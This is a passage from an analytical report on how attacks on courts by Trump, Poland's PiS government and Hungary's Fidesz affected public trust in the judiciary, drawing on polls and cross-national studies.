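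Republicans had mixed opinions of the Court's 2026 rulings. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 39% of them favoured the decision against Trump's tariffs and 40% favoured the one on birthright citizenship, but 81% favoured the asylum decision and 80% favoured the one that let states bar transgender athletes from women's sports. Republicans' approval of the Court was the same, 74%, among those who thought it often ruled for Trump and those who thought it rarely or never did.

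The same pollsters had asked in May how the Court should decide several pending cases, and in July whether people favoured the decisions. The table compares Republicans' answers.

| Outcome | Wanted it in May | Favoured the ruling in July |
|---|---|---|
| Trump may not limit birthright citizenship | 43% | 40% |
| States may count postal ballots that arrive late | 32% | 45% |
| Trump may not remove a Federal Reserve governor | 40% | 51% |
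| Presidents may remove heads of independent agencies | 46% | 58% |
| Parties may coordinate spending freely with candidates | 26% | 59% |

On four of the five issues, Republicans viewed the Court's position more favourably after it ruled than before, including two on which it ruled against Trump. The wording differed between the polls, and some people may be more willing to accept a decision once it has been made. Still, the polls show little sign that Republicans turned against the Court's decisions.

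Birthright citizenship is the exception. It was also the best known of the June decisions in the July survey, where 40% of adults said they had heard a lot about it, compared with 21% for the ruling on late ballots. Trump's attacks may have stopped Republicans from moving towards the Court on this issue. But many people probably already had firm opinions about citizenship, which is unlikely for spending by party committees.

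In July 2026, after months of insults from Trump, 82% of Republicans who approved of him also approved of the Court, compared with 43% of Republicans who disapproved of him. This suggests that people who trust Trump had not followed his lead, since his most loyal supporters should otherwise have turned against the Court first. However, a single poll can't show how either group's opinion had changed, and approval among his supporters may once have been even higher.

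Trump's complaints also did not persuade more Americans that the Court was too liberal. In September 2025, 17% held that view, according to the Miami Herald. Lotz reports that the figure was again 17% a year later, while 43% called the Court too conservative.

In experiments, accusing judges of acting politically seems to reduce support for courts more than other attacks do. Between May and July 2026, the share of Americans who thought politics was the justices' main motive rose by 7 points in both parties, from 36% to 43% among Republicans and from 67% to 74% among Democrats. Democrats are unlikely to have taken the idea from Trump. The decisions at the end of the term could have produced both increases, since each party had reason to dislike some of them.

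Republicans may also have been unhappy with government in general. Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) reports the Court's record low alongside poor ratings for the president and Congress. Trump's approval among his 2024 voters fell from 84% in May 2025 to 71% a week after the November midterm elections, according to Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026).

Approval of the Court is 39 points lower among Trump's Republican critics than among his Republican supporters. If Republicans who become dissatisfied with Trump come to view the Court as his existing Republican critics do, a 13-point fall in his approval would lower the Court's by roughly 5 points. That would be most of the decline in the online polls, even if his attacks had no effect. But the 39-point gap compares different Republicans in a single survey, and nobody has shown that those who become dissatisfied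 with Trump also become dissatisfied with the Court.

Trump's attacks could still have had an indirect effect by drawing attention to the cases he lost, since few people follow the Court closely and a president's angry posts are hard to miss. In July, 63% of Republicans believed that the Court rarely or never ruled for him, up from 55% in May, although it had just given him several important victories. By September the figure had fallen to 54%. Even if the attacks misled Republicans about the Court's record, those who held the mistaken belief approved of the Court no less than other Republicans did.

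These results suggest that disappointing rulings and a general loss of confidence in government explain changes in opinion of the courts better than persuasion by Trump does. His attacks could still have had a moderate effect, particularly in the weeks after the tariff decision.

### Disapproving of judges and disobeying them

Republicans can be unhappy with the Court and still want the president to obey it. *Americans Continue to Agree* (2026) describes two YouGov surveys for States United, an organisation that campaigns for democratic institutions. In May 2026, three months after the tariff ruling, 55% of Republicans and about nine in ten Democrats agreed that Trump should respect court rulings that declare his administration's actions illegal. Only 15% of Republicans disagreed, 8 points fewer than in June 2025, even though Republican approval of the Court had slipped over the same period.

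The remaining 30% of Republicans took neither side, and the survey came before the birthright ruling. Republicans were also more willing to see Trump obey the Supreme Court than courts in general, and 68% said in June 2025 that he should respect the Supreme Court's rulings. An unpopular district judge therefore has less protection than the national figures imply. People can also set aside their general principles in a particular dispute, as many Republicans did in 2025 when they wanted deportations to continue despite a court order.

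Support for ignoring judges rose for a time among Republicans. In the weekly surveys behind the Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America* (2025), about 12% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed in January 2025 that their own party's officials should sometimes consider ignoring decisions by judges appointed by the other party's presidents. By early April, the figure was close to 24% among Republicans and 10% among Democrats. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, it reached 30%.

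This is the clearest sign in 2025 of Republicans becoming less willing to accept a court's authority. Republican support peaked about three weeks after Trump demanded Boasberg's impeachment, but the parties had begun to diverge in February, before that demand, when district judges were blocking Trump's policies. The Polarization Research Lab suggests that the court orders may be responsible. By mid-May, Republican support had dropped to 18%, still above its January level. The question was also largely hypothetical for Democrats, who were out of power in Washington, whereas Republicans were being asked about something their own president might do that week.

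Opinion on proposals to change the Supreme Court is a closer measure of diffuse support. Conway reports that 53% of Americans favoured adding justices in September 2026. The same pollsters had recorded between 48% and 54% since 2021, up from 42% in 2019, so most of the increase came before Trump's second term. In May 2026, 62% of Democrats wanted a larger Court and 61% of Republicans opposed one, so the president's supporters were still defending the Court's present structure.

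Fixed terms for justices are much more popular. In May, 79% of Americans supported them, including 73% of Republicans. But people can favour fixed terms without wanting a weaker Court. A single long term might even make justices more independent of politics than they are now, when they can choose to retire under a president they like.

Davis and Hitt's six statements measure diffuse support better than any of these questions. One of them, that justices who keep ruling against the majority should be removed, resembles Trump's demand for Boasberg's impeachment. But Davis and Hitt's surveys end in December 2024, a month before Trump took office again, so they can't show whether diffuse support among Republicans fell along with approval.

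They found that people with a strong commitment to the rule of law in general had higher diffuse support for the Court, but people who objected to recent examples of presidential overreach had lower diffuse support. The Americans most alarmed by Trump's treatment of the law may therefore be among those least attached to the Court that is supposed to restrain him, so a president's defiance may not rally the public behind it.

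### Threats against judges

Hostility can also weaken courts without changing public opinion, by frightening judges into softening their rulings. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, counted 564 threats against them in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bright Line Watch's *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump's second term* (2026). There had been more than 500 a year since 2023, so the total alone doesn't show that Trump's attacks caused an increase. Anonymous senders have also ordered pizzas to judges' homes, often in the name of Daniel Anderl, Judge Esther Salas's son, who was murdered in 2020 by a man posing as a delivery driver. In a survey of 21 federal judges in early 2026, 47% of those who answered a question about reprisals, or ten people at most, feared harassment if they ruled against the government, and 7% feared violence. NYU School of Law's *Threats to the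 Independence of the Federal Judiciary*, which draws on interviews with 34 judges appointed by presidents of both parties, concludes that threats, disinformation and defiance of court orders now endanger judicial independence.

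## Poland's campaign against its judges and public trust

Law and Justice (PiS), Jarosław Kaczyński's national-conservative party, governed Poland from autumn 2015 until December 2023. It attacked judges and also changed who appointed them and who could punish them. In the United States, by contrast, federal judges still hold office for life despite Trump's attacks. Polls cover PiS's eight years in power and the period since, but the attacks and the new laws came together, so Poles who lost faith in the courts could have been reacting to either.

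### The "caste" and the new laws

Kaczyński argued that Poland had never completed its break with communism in 1989 and that the old elites still had too much influence. PiS counted judges among those elites and called them a "caste" that answered to nobody. Kubińska and Luining quote examples of this language in *In (Our) Courts We Trust!*. Kaczyński called the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional, "the bastion of everything in Poland that is bad". The justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, said that one new law would protect the democratic rule of law against "judiocracy". Wójcik (2020) reports for the news site OKO.press that President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally campaigning for re-election, said around the start of 2020 that judges "pretend to be fair and honest".

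Duda denied the judges' honesty and Ziobro denied their right to decide, so both remarks are attacks. PiS also complained that the courts were slow, which many people already believed. In a 2013 poll, 51% of Poles named long proceedings as the main problem with the judiciary. Even Bartłomiej Przymusiński, a judge in Poznań, agreed with many of the party's diagnoses, according to Słomczyński's *Judges hated and faxed off* (2019). Voters who had waited years for a judgment may have been more willing to believe what else PiS said about judges.

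An advertising campaign called "Just Courts" (*Sprawiedliwe sądy*) accompanied the reforms. *The Average Citizen Vs. The Court* (2018) examines how the campaign might have influenced Poles' view of the judiciary, and suggests that its influence could help explain why protests shrank while parliament kept passing contested bills. But smaller protests are weak evidence of persuasion, because people also stop protesting when they think it achieves nothing.

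PiS took control of appointments and discipline in stages:

- In 2015 and 2016, it refused to recognise Constitutional Tribunal judges whom its predecessors had lawfully appointed, and installed its own.
- In 2016, it merged the posts of justice minister and prosecutor general.
- In 2018, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, gained the power to choose 15 of the 25 members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Judges' own assemblies had previously chosen them.
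- New disciplinary rules, a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court and a law that critics called the "muzzle law" made it easier to punish judges, including those who questioned the new appointments.

The change to the council had the widest reach because it affected who became a judge in ordinary courts nationwide. In July 2017, people in 250 towns and cities protested against the government's plans for the courts. Duda vetoed two of the three bills before him (Matczak, 2017), but parliament passed revised versions within months. In December 2019, after a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, Poland's Supreme Court held that the Disciplinary Chamber was not an independent court, according to *Nations in Transit 2020*. The government was by then promoting the muzzle law.

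### The smear scandal of 2019

Some of the campaign was secret. In August 2019, the news site Onet published leaked messages suggesting that Łukasz Piebiak, a deputy justice minister, had backed an effort to discredit judges who criticised the government. He resigned on 20 August after the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, demanded answers, according to Bloomberg's *Top Polish Official Accused of Campaign Harassing Judges Resigns*.

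VSquare reports that Piebiak gave judges' personal information to a woman known as Emilia, who passed it to pro-government media and used it in abusive tweets. Members of a private WhatsApp group called "Kasta", Polish for "caste", exchanged ideas and instructions for attacking judges online. Judges told Słomczyński about an account called KastaWatch, which posted photographs of them with the caption "These will be our next targets".

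After Onet exposed the operation, the public could blame PiS for it. In Kantar polls, support for the party fell from 44% on 13 August to 39% on 22 August. *Polish Campaign to Discredit Judges Dents Ruling Party's Support* (Strzelecki, 2019) quotes an analyst who called the drop "clearly the effect of the scandal at the Justice Ministry".

The five-point drop doesn't clearly show that voters punished PiS. TVN24 points out that the PiS speaker of parliament had also just resigned over private trips on government aircraft. A five-point change between two ordinary-sized polls is also only slightly larger than chance alone could produce. If voters did punish PiS, they soon stopped. The party won 43.6% of the vote in October, and although a vote share isn't fully comparable with a poll that may include undecided people, PiS clearly kept most of its support.

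PiS also benefited from its policies on other matters. Szczerbiak (2018), in *How is the conflict over judicial reforms affecting Polish politics*, had argued a year earlier that the party was in tune with most Poles on the social and economic issues they cared about most. He thought that many people had misgivings about the court reforms, but that the opposition offered little except a defence of an unpopular judicial system. Polish voters behaved much like the Americans in the experiments with senators, who gave more weight to party and policy than to a court's independence.

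### Few people outside the party accepted the charge

Ipsos tested the "caste" charge fairly directly in two polls for OKO.press, in March 2017 and February 2020, by asking respondents to choose between two descriptions of PiS's policy towards the courts. One called it an attempt to limit the privileges of a judicial community that "answers to no other authority and cannot reform itself". The other called it an unacceptable attempt to violate the rule of law and give politicians control of the judiciary.

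| Answer | March 2017 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on judges' privileges | 39% | 31% |
| An unacceptable attack | 51% | 55% |
| Don't know (remainder) | 10% | 14% |

The second poll surveyed 1,013 people by telephone. If the first was about the same size, the 4-point rise in "unacceptable attack" could be due to chance, but the 8-point fall in "privileges" is too large to be. Agreement with PiS's position therefore fell over three years in which the party had the support of state media, a government ministry and the president. The opposing answer gained half of the 8 points, and "don't know" gained the other half.

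Wójcik, an open critic of the reforms, concludes that the party's propaganda had failed to convince most Poles. The question can't fully support that conclusion, because someone who believed PiS wanted to control judges might have chosen "unacceptable attack" while also accepting much of the party's charge that judges were an overprivileged "caste".

The party's own supporters were far more likely to accept the charge. In 2020, 62% of PiS voters chose the "privileges" answer, 19% saw an unacceptable attack and 20% had no opinion. Among voters for the centrist Civic Coalition and for the Left, 89% saw an attack. This pattern fits research on source credibility, although people who already resented judges may also have been more likely to vote for PiS. Among those planning to vote for Duda, 43% either saw an attack on the courts or had no opinion.

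Answers to an open-ended question suggest that the campaign was even less successful. In June 2022, almost seven years after it began, the public polling foundation CBOS asked people to name up to three of the biggest problems in the justice system in their own words. Only 5% mentioned nepotism, cronyism, a judicial "caste" or anything similar, and 6% complained of judges' incompetence, neglect of duty or impunity, according to CBOS's *Społeczne oceny wymiaru sprawiedliwości* (2022). Far more people, 31%, complained of delays. More than a quarter of answers criticised political interference, including PiS's wish to subordinate the courts.

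Poles' opinion of judges themselves also barely changed, even though the PiS government spent years insulting them. In 2012, three years before PiS took office, 19% of Poles had a positive attitude to judges and 23% a negative one. The figures were 22% and 24% in 2017, and 19% and 23% in 2026, with about half the population neutral each time. Opposite shifts among different parties' voters could have cancelled out in these averages. In 2026, 37% of PiS voters had a negative attitude to judges, compared with 10% of Civic Coalition voters, but the national figures don't show whether the two groups were as far apart in 2012.

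By the end of its time in office, PiS had also failed to persuade most Poles that its reforms worked. In a January 2023 survey by SW Research, reported by the English-language news site Notes from Poland (2023), 8.6% of respondents thought that courts functioned better than before 2015, 52.8% thought they did not, 18% saw no difference and the rest had no opinion. Faster courts had been one of the government's main promises, but in a December 2021 poll by IBRiS, 71.9% thought the reforms had not made courts faster. Morawiecki himself said in December 2022 that the judiciary had reached "a state of semi-collapse", which many observers took as criticism of Ziobro, his rival within the coalition.

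### Two decades of ratings

Poles had a poor opinion of their justice system well before PiS began its campaign. Matczak calls the public's exceptionally low trust a familiar part of Polish legal culture and links it to long delays, sentences that many people considered too lenient, and resentment of an economic transition that had not benefited everyone. CBOS has asked the same question about the system six times since 2005. The table combines the strong and moderate answers.

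| Date | Good | Bad | Hard to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| April 2007 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| December 2012 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| February 2017 | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| June 2022 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| June 2026 | 26% | 61% | 13% |

In the latest figures, from Feliksiak and Kujawski's *Społeczna ocena wymiaru sprawiedliwości* (2026), 61% of respondents rated the justice system badly, the same share as in 2012. A comparison of those two years alone would show no effect from the campaign or the reforms.

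Ratings of the justice system fell by 8 points under PiS between 2017 and 2022, but from a higher level than in 2012. CBOS did not ask the question between 2012 and 2017, so the earlier rise may have come before PiS took office or in its first year. The question covers the whole justice system, including prosecutors, who worked under Ziobro from 2016, so some of the people who rated it badly may have been thinking of him.

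In a 2026 CBOS survey, about half of Poles said their views of the courts came mainly from television and newspapers, and only 15% said they relied mainly on their own experience. Among people who had dealt with a court in the previous five years, or whose family or friends had, 43% thought the court had worked well, little changed from 47% in 2012. Only 26% of all Poles rated the court system as good. These results suggest that politics and the media affect ratings of the system more than anything that happens in courtrooms. But the 43% figure comes from a question about a particular court rather than the whole system, and people often rate the part they know above the whole.

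IBRiS has measured trust in the courts since 2016. Its figures show a sharp deterioration after PiS lost power.

| Year | Trust | Distrust | Neither (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| 2024 | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| 2025 | 36% | 57% | 7% |

Notes from Poland (2025) reports that the 57% distrust in September 2025 was the highest IBRiS had recorded. Distrust rose by 16 points in two years, but trust fell by only 2, so most of the increase matches a fall in the share of people who took neither side.

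Strong trust had begun to decline much earlier. Polskie Radio (2025) reports that 12.9% of Poles "definitely" trusted the courts in 2016, 5.3% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2025. Most of that decline took place under PiS. Experiments in the United States indicate that strong supporters of courts are the ones who punish politicians for weakening them. If the same is true in Poland, the loss of these supporters matters more than their number suggests.

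Other institutions lost trust at about the same time. *Public trust* (Kujawski, 2026) reports that 37% of Poles trusted the courts and 51% distrusted them in a February 2026 survey. Since 2024, trust in the government and even in NATO had fallen by 11 points, in parliament by 9 and in the media by 7. Growing distrust of institutions in general could therefore explain part of the courts' loss of trust.

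### PiS voters change their minds

CBOS's national ratings changed little between 2022 and 2026, with good ratings down 2 points and bad ones up 6. But among party supporters, opinion almost reversed.

| Voters | Good, 2022 | Bad, 2022 | Good, 2026 | Bad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiS | 45% | 40% | 19% | 72% |
| Civic Coalition | 16% | 72% | 38% | 53% |
| The Left | 18% | 72% | 33% | 53% |
| Confederation (far right) | 25% | 69% | 23% | 71% |

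A coalition under Donald Tusk, the leader of Civic Coalition, replaced PiS in government in December 2023. PiS voters' good ratings then fell by 26 points, and Civic Coalition voters' rose by 22. Confederation was in opposition under both governments, and its voters' ratings barely changed. At least one of the surveys included few Left and Confederation voters, and people also switch parties, but the changes for the two largest parties are much too big to be chance.

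Many Poles therefore seem to rate the justice system partly by who governs the country, so it is hard to blame the "caste" campaign directly for the low ratings of 2026. PiS voters were the most likely to believe the charge, yet in 2022 they were the most satisfied with the system, presumably because many of them thought their party was fixing it. When politicians attack judges and then capture the courts, their supporters' opinion of the courts can apparently improve, at least until those politicians lose an election.

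Politicians and lawyers give other reasons for the decline since 2023. Tusk's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, admits there have been problems but blames obstruction by Duda and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, who is also aligned with PiS. In February 2026, Nawrocki vetoed a bill to reform the National Council of the Judiciary and said it would only increase "legal chaos", according to Notes from Poland (2026). The bill would have undone changes that PiS has long defended as a way to remove the remnants of communism and make courts more efficient.

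The government has also replaced prosecutors and court presidents in ways whose legality is disputed. Tusk said in 2024 that some of his actions to restore democracy might be "not fully compliant with the law", and he blamed the legal mess PiS had left. Each side now recognises some judicial institutions and rejects others. Krystian Markiewicz, a judge who opposed PiS's reforms, thinks the public can hardly be expected to trust courts in such a crisis, especially as cases are taking longer. Przemysław Rosati, the head of the Supreme Bar Council, blames politicians of all parties.

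The presidents' vetoes can explain some of the government's failures to repair the system, but not all of them. Tusk's coalition promised to separate the posts of justice minister and prosecutor general again and has simply not done so. Delays are a good explanation for general dissatisfaction, since the share of Poles who named them as a major problem rose from 31% in 2022 to 38% in 2026. But they can't explain why PiS voters and Civic Coalition voters, who face the same delays, moved in opposite directions. The change of government and the dispute over which judges are legitimate explain that more convincingly.

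### The Tribunal that PiS controlled

A question about "the courts" covers institutions that PiS treated very differently. PiS could take over the Constitutional Tribunal with a few appointments, but the ordinary courts had thousands of judges, many of whom resisted. After PiS gained control of the Tribunal, it kept attacking judges on other courts, and the Tribunal joined in. In April 2020, the Tribunal suggested that a legally correct action by the Supreme Court could still be improper or immoral, and remarked that Polish judges wear the Polish eagle on their robes, not the emblem of the European Union.

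Kubińska and Luining argue that PiS needed the public both to distrust the Tribunal and to trust it. Distrust helped to justify replacing the old judges. Once the new judges were in place, the party wanted people to accept their decisions as the work of an independent court, so that it could leave unpopular choices to them. Wojciech Sadurski, a constitutional lawyer whom they cite, points out that a court can't shield the governing party from blame if everyone can see that it depends on that party.

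The abortion issue tested the plan. After mass protests in 2016, PiS had dropped a bill to restrict abortion. On 22 October 2020, during a pandemic ban on gatherings, the Tribunal ruled that allowing abortion for serious foetal abnormalities was unconstitutional. Hundreds of thousands of people protested despite the ban. The table shows how Poles rated the Tribunal's work in CBOS surveys.

| Date | Good | Bad | No clear opinion |
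|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| September 2020 | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| November 2020 | 20% | 59% | 21% |

Bad ratings of the Tribunal rose by 21 points in the five years when PiS attacked it and then took it over, and by 26 points in the two months around the abortion ruling. The early reforms did have an effect, as bad ratings were already 16 points higher by April 2016 than before the reforms. But the reforms seemed abstract to many people, and almost half of Poles had no opinion of the Tribunal in 2015. The abortion ruling affected people personally, including some who took little interest in politics or law.

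PiS politicians defended the ruling as the will of the people and a legal duty, and compared it to a Tribunal judgment of 1997. But a year later, 67% of Poles rejected the ruling and 24% accepted it, and 64% of PiS voters favoured legal abortion in some circumstances, up from 52%. As in the United States in 2015, the court lost support without any attack from the government, although it drew plenty of criticism from opposition politicians and protesters.

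These comparisons are limited because, as Kubińska and Luining warn, CBOS asked about trust in some surveys and support or satisfaction in others, and never re-interviewed the same people. The questions about the Tribunal's work come closest to measuring specific support, so the answers don't show whether Poles wanted a weaker constitutional court.

### When distrust is accurate

The percentage of Poles who told pollsters in late 2020 that they distrusted the Tribunal could include both people who had accepted PiS's propaganda and people who had noticed what PiS did. Someone in the first group might believe that the Tribunal was still full of former communists protecting their privileges, while someone in the second might believe that PiS had chosen the judges and that they were doing what the party wanted.

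The second person had good evidence. PiS had installed judges in seats that others had lawfully won. The judges who objected to the abortion ruling included Piotr Pszczółkowski, a former PiS member whom the Sejm had elected to the Tribunal in December 2015. He wrote in his dissent that the members of parliament who brought the case had enough votes to change the law themselves but had shifted the burden to the Tribunal. Polish and European courts have also found that the reformed National Council of the Judiciary was not legitimate, which casts doubt on the status of about 3,000 judges appointed since 2017.

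People who value independent courts ought to lose trust in a court that stops being independent. Their distrust may even come from strong diffuse support for the institution as it used to be. If trust in the Tribunal had stayed high after 2016, that could have meant the public had not noticed the takeover or did not mind it.

In the 2022 survey, CBOS asked whether it was a good idea for parliament, instead of judges, to choose the judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary. The answers help to separate the two kinds of distrust because they reflect diffuse support more closely than a rating does.

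| Voters | Rated the justice system badly | Opposed parliament's choosing the judges | Favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition | 72% | 83% | 2% |
| The Left | 72% | 81% | 2% |
| PiS | 40% | 11% | 60% |

The groups most dissatisfied with the justice system in 2022 were also the most opposed to political control of it. Much of their dissatisfaction therefore seems to be a response to judicial capture. Party loyalty could explain some of the pattern, since opponents of PiS were likely to dislike a change it had introduced. A better test would be to ask Civic Coalition voters whether they would still object if their own party's majority chose the judges.

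Nationally, 37% opposed the change in 2017, before it took effect, and 39% opposed it in 2022, while support fell from 33% to 28%. PiS's campaign had not increased public demand for political control of judges, but opponents were still short of a majority because about three in ten Poles had no opinion in both years.

PiS voters' distrust of the courts since 2023 is harder to interpret. Some may be repeating what their party says about Tusk, and others may still believe the courts belong to a caste. But they can also point to real events, such as the government's disputed replacement of court presidents. When Poles named the system's problems in their own words in 2026, 18% mentioned politicisation and another 9% mentioned the disputes over the council, the Tribunal and judicial appointments. Only 4% complained of judges' incompetence, neglect of duty or impunity. Supporters of either camp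 could have given the first two answers while blaming the other side's politicians.

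## Evidence from Hungary, Israel and Mexico and from comparisons across countries

Comparisons with other countries give a rough idea of how trust in Polish courts would have changed if PiS had left judges alone, which Polish polls can't show by themselves. If trust falls across Europe at once, the cause is more likely to be a recession or a war than one government's treatment of its judges.

### Countries with and without attacks

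Magalhães and Garoupa (2023), whom Juzgenbayev cites, made this comparison for Turkey, Hungary and Poland. They used Eurobarometer, a regular survey that asks people in many European countries whether they trust their judicial system. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in trust in countries whose governments attacked judicial independence and subtracts the change in the other countries. For example, if trust fell by 8 points in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 points.

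The method assumes that trust would have changed equally in both groups without the attacks. To check this, the researchers looked only at the years before any of the three governments acted and ran the analysis as if the attacks had begun midway through that period. They found no effect.

The real attacks reduced trust in courts, but the decline was much clearer among people whose ideology was far from the government's. Many others continued to trust courts that had become politically compliant.

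In Armaly's experiments, by contrast, a politician's own supporters turned against the Court. Both results can be true because Armaly's participants only read hostile remarks, while people in Turkey, Hungary and Poland also saw their governments take control of courts. The Polish polls of 2022 suggest that a takeover can please a government's supporters and alienate its opponents.

*Return to Power* (Dodds, Joński and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hostile rhetoric, which may intimidate judges but does not change their legal powers, from changes to judicial institutions. It compares Hungary, Poland and the United States from 1990 to 2023 using an index of government attacks on the judiciary from V-Dem, a research project that rates democracies. One way to estimate the effect of rhetoric alone would be to compare such an index with public trust in courts, country by country.

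### Breaking the rules or rewriting them

Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *The varying effect of court-curbing*, argues that the public's reaction depends on how a government weakens its courts. A government can curb courts formally, through constitutional and legal reform, or informally, through unconstitutional means such as unilaterally removing judges or threatening to remove them. Informal curbing should reduce public confidence in courts more because it lacks a solid legal basis, whereas people may accept a new system that parliament created by the proper procedure, at least until the changes take effect.

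To test this, Aydin-Cakir used the synthetic control method on Hungary, where court curbing was mostly formal, and Poland, where it was mostly informal. For Poland, the method combines data from other countries to create an artificial "Poland" in which confidence in the judiciary closely matched that in the real Poland before PiS took office. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. Aydin-Cakir reports that PiS's measures reduced confidence by almost 15 percent, whereas Hungary had no significant decline. If the 15 percent is a relative decline rather than a drop in percentage points, it would take confidence from 40% to about 34%.

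A gap of this kind can appear even when ordinary polls show no fall in confidence. The share of Poles who gave the justice system a good rating was the same in 2022 as in 2012, but the estimate could still be right if confidence rose in similar countries over that period.

However, there is only one country of each type, so the difference could be due to something other than the method of curbing courts, such as the government's popularity. A party needs a very large majority to rewrite the constitution alone, which Hungary's governing party had and Poland's PiS did not. If trust falls mainly among a government's opponents, a more popular government should cause a smaller average decline whatever methods it uses.

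An experiment in Turkey gives some reason to doubt that the method matters. For *On motives and means* (2024), researchers interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,014 people face to face. Any form of curbing the Constitutional Court lowered confidence in it, and reactions depended heavily on whether respondents supported the government. Adding a populist justification for the measures made no difference to trust.

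### Two rulings in the middle of a survey

In Argentina, by chance, a researcher could measure opinion just before and just after courts ruled against the government. In March 2013, President Cristina Fernández announced a plan to "democratize the judiciary". Its most disputed part concerned the Judicial Council, which helps to select and remove federal judges. Judges, lawyers and academics had each elected their own representatives to the council. The new law let all voters choose these representatives and required candidates to belong to a party. A lower court ruled against the law on 11 June, and the Supreme Court struck it down on 18 June.

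The polling organisation Latinobarómetro happened to interview 1,200 Argentines between 1 and 30 June. In *Trust in the Judiciary and Partisan Reactions to Judicial Checks*, Gandur (2025) compared people interviewed before the first ruling with those interviewed after each one. The table shows the change in the probability of having at least "some" trust in the judiciary. A change of −0.30 means 30 fewer people in every 100 had that much trust.

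| Ruling | Government supporters | Opposition supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower court | −0.27 to −0.32 | No significant change |
| Supreme Court | −0.24 to −0.37 | +0.25 to +0.30 |

Each range covers several ways of adjusting for differences between the groups, since interviewers reached some places only before or only after a ruling. People interviewed later were better educated, for example. The main estimates leave out everyone who supported no party, which makes the groups much smaller. In a further analysis, these people also lost trust after the rulings.

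Right after the Supreme Court's decision, the president's chief of staff called it an affront to the Argentine people, while an opposition leader praised the Court's honesty and independence. Argentines therefore heard the verdict and their own party's opinion of it at almost the same time, as Kenyatta's supporters did in Kenya. Gandur thinks people mainly learned from the rulings which side the judges were on. Evidence that the Supreme Court's decision had larger effects on better-informed people fits this idea, but such people are also more likely to hear what their leaders say.

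Trust in courts can thus rise or fall among both a government's supporters and its opponents. When courts resist the government, its supporters lose trust and its opponents may gain it. Opponents lose trust if the government takes over the courts.

### Hungary under Orbán

Viktor Orbán's national-conservative party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without help. The Constitutional Court repeatedly ruled against the government, and the government responded by changing the Court's membership and powers, as Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, recounts. Bakó (2023), in *National Democracy vs European Rule of Law*, sets out the main steps:

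- Fidesz raised the number of constitutional judges from 11 to 15 and lengthened their terms to 12 years.
- Every party group in parliament had sent one member to the committee that nominates these judges. Fidesz made the committee reflect each party's strength, which gave it control.
- When the Court struck down laws, Fidesz put their provisions into the constitution. It then barred the Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.
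- It restricted the Court's power to review laws on the budget and other public finances.

By September 2014, most of the Court's members were judges for whom only Fidesz had voted. The Court then avoided conflict, mostly by delaying politically sensitive cases or not deciding them.

Fidesz also pushed out critics, including András Baka, who lost his post as president of the Supreme Court after criticising the government's plans. Adrienn Laczó, who resigned in protest after 24 years as a judge, said that promotion in the ordinary courts came to depend on loyalty to the government and that sensitive cases went to judges it considered reliable. Realtid's *Ungerns nya regering står inför krav på rättsreformer* reports her account, along with a government decree of February 2026 that ordered courts to drop municipalities' lawsuits against a state tax.

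For 16 years, voters did not punish Fidesz for any of this. It won 2.7 million votes in 2010, 2.3 million in 2014, 2.8 million in 2018 and 3 million in 2022. Bakó concludes that there was little demand among Hungarians for limits on state power, an attitude she traces partly to the socialist era.

Votes are a crude measure of what people think of courts, though. Many voters care more about other things, and Fidesz had redrawn constituencies and changed other electoral rules to its advantage. Even in 2022, it won 3 million votes from an electorate of 8.2 million. Hungarians also cared about the state of their courts. In a survey of eight EU countries, people in Hungary and Poland trusted the European Court of Justice much more than their own high courts.

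Aydin-Cakir attributes the lack of a significant decline in confidence to Fidesz mostly following legal procedure. Vincze (2023), in *Schrödinger's Judiciary*, suggests another explanation. Politically important cases, such as those about elections, public contracts or the media, are concentrated in and around Budapest. In other cases, courts may work without interference, and the government may even want them to appear independent. Someone with an ordinary dispute in a provincial town could then get a fair hearing and see no reason to lose trust.

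Pressure on the government came largely from abroad. The EU was withholding roughly €18 billion because of weaknesses in the rule of law.

### Hungary since the 2026 election

In April 2026, Péter Magyar's opposition party, Tisza, won 141 of 199 seats and Fidesz won 52, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*. This gave Magyar the same power to change the constitution that Orbán had used. In June he announced "Operation Purgatory", a campaign against what he called a political and economic mafia. ČT24's *Magyarův „Očistný oheň“ spaluje kořeny orbánismu. Budí ale i obavy* reports that he pressed the president of the Constitutional Court, the prosecutor general and others to resign.

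Magyar accuses the constitutional judges of being Orbán's tools. This is an attack too, although in Hungary there is strong evidence for the charge.

taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* reports that a constitutional amendment in Hungary is now forcing judges out. The amendment sets an age limit of 70 and excludes anyone who has sat in parliament for more than 12 years. The first judge forced out was Csaba Hende, a former defence minister who had sat in parliament for Fidesz for about 20 years. Fidesz members walked out during the vote on his successor, and Orbán accused Magyar of "arbitrary rule".

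Some supporters of independent courts are also uneasy. Human rights organisations and legal experts have criticised the speed of the amendments and warned of a dangerous precedent. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls removing the country's president and the Court's president perilous but necessary. In August, Baka, the judge Orbán had removed, was about to become head of state, according to *Ungarn auf Reformkurs* (Bayer, 2026).

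In Hungary, trust in the courts could now fall among Fidesz voters and rise among Tisza voters, much as it reversed among party supporters in Poland after PiS lost power. If this happens before the courts' work has changed much, then many Hungarians are also judging the courts by who controls them.

### Israel and the 2023 overhaul

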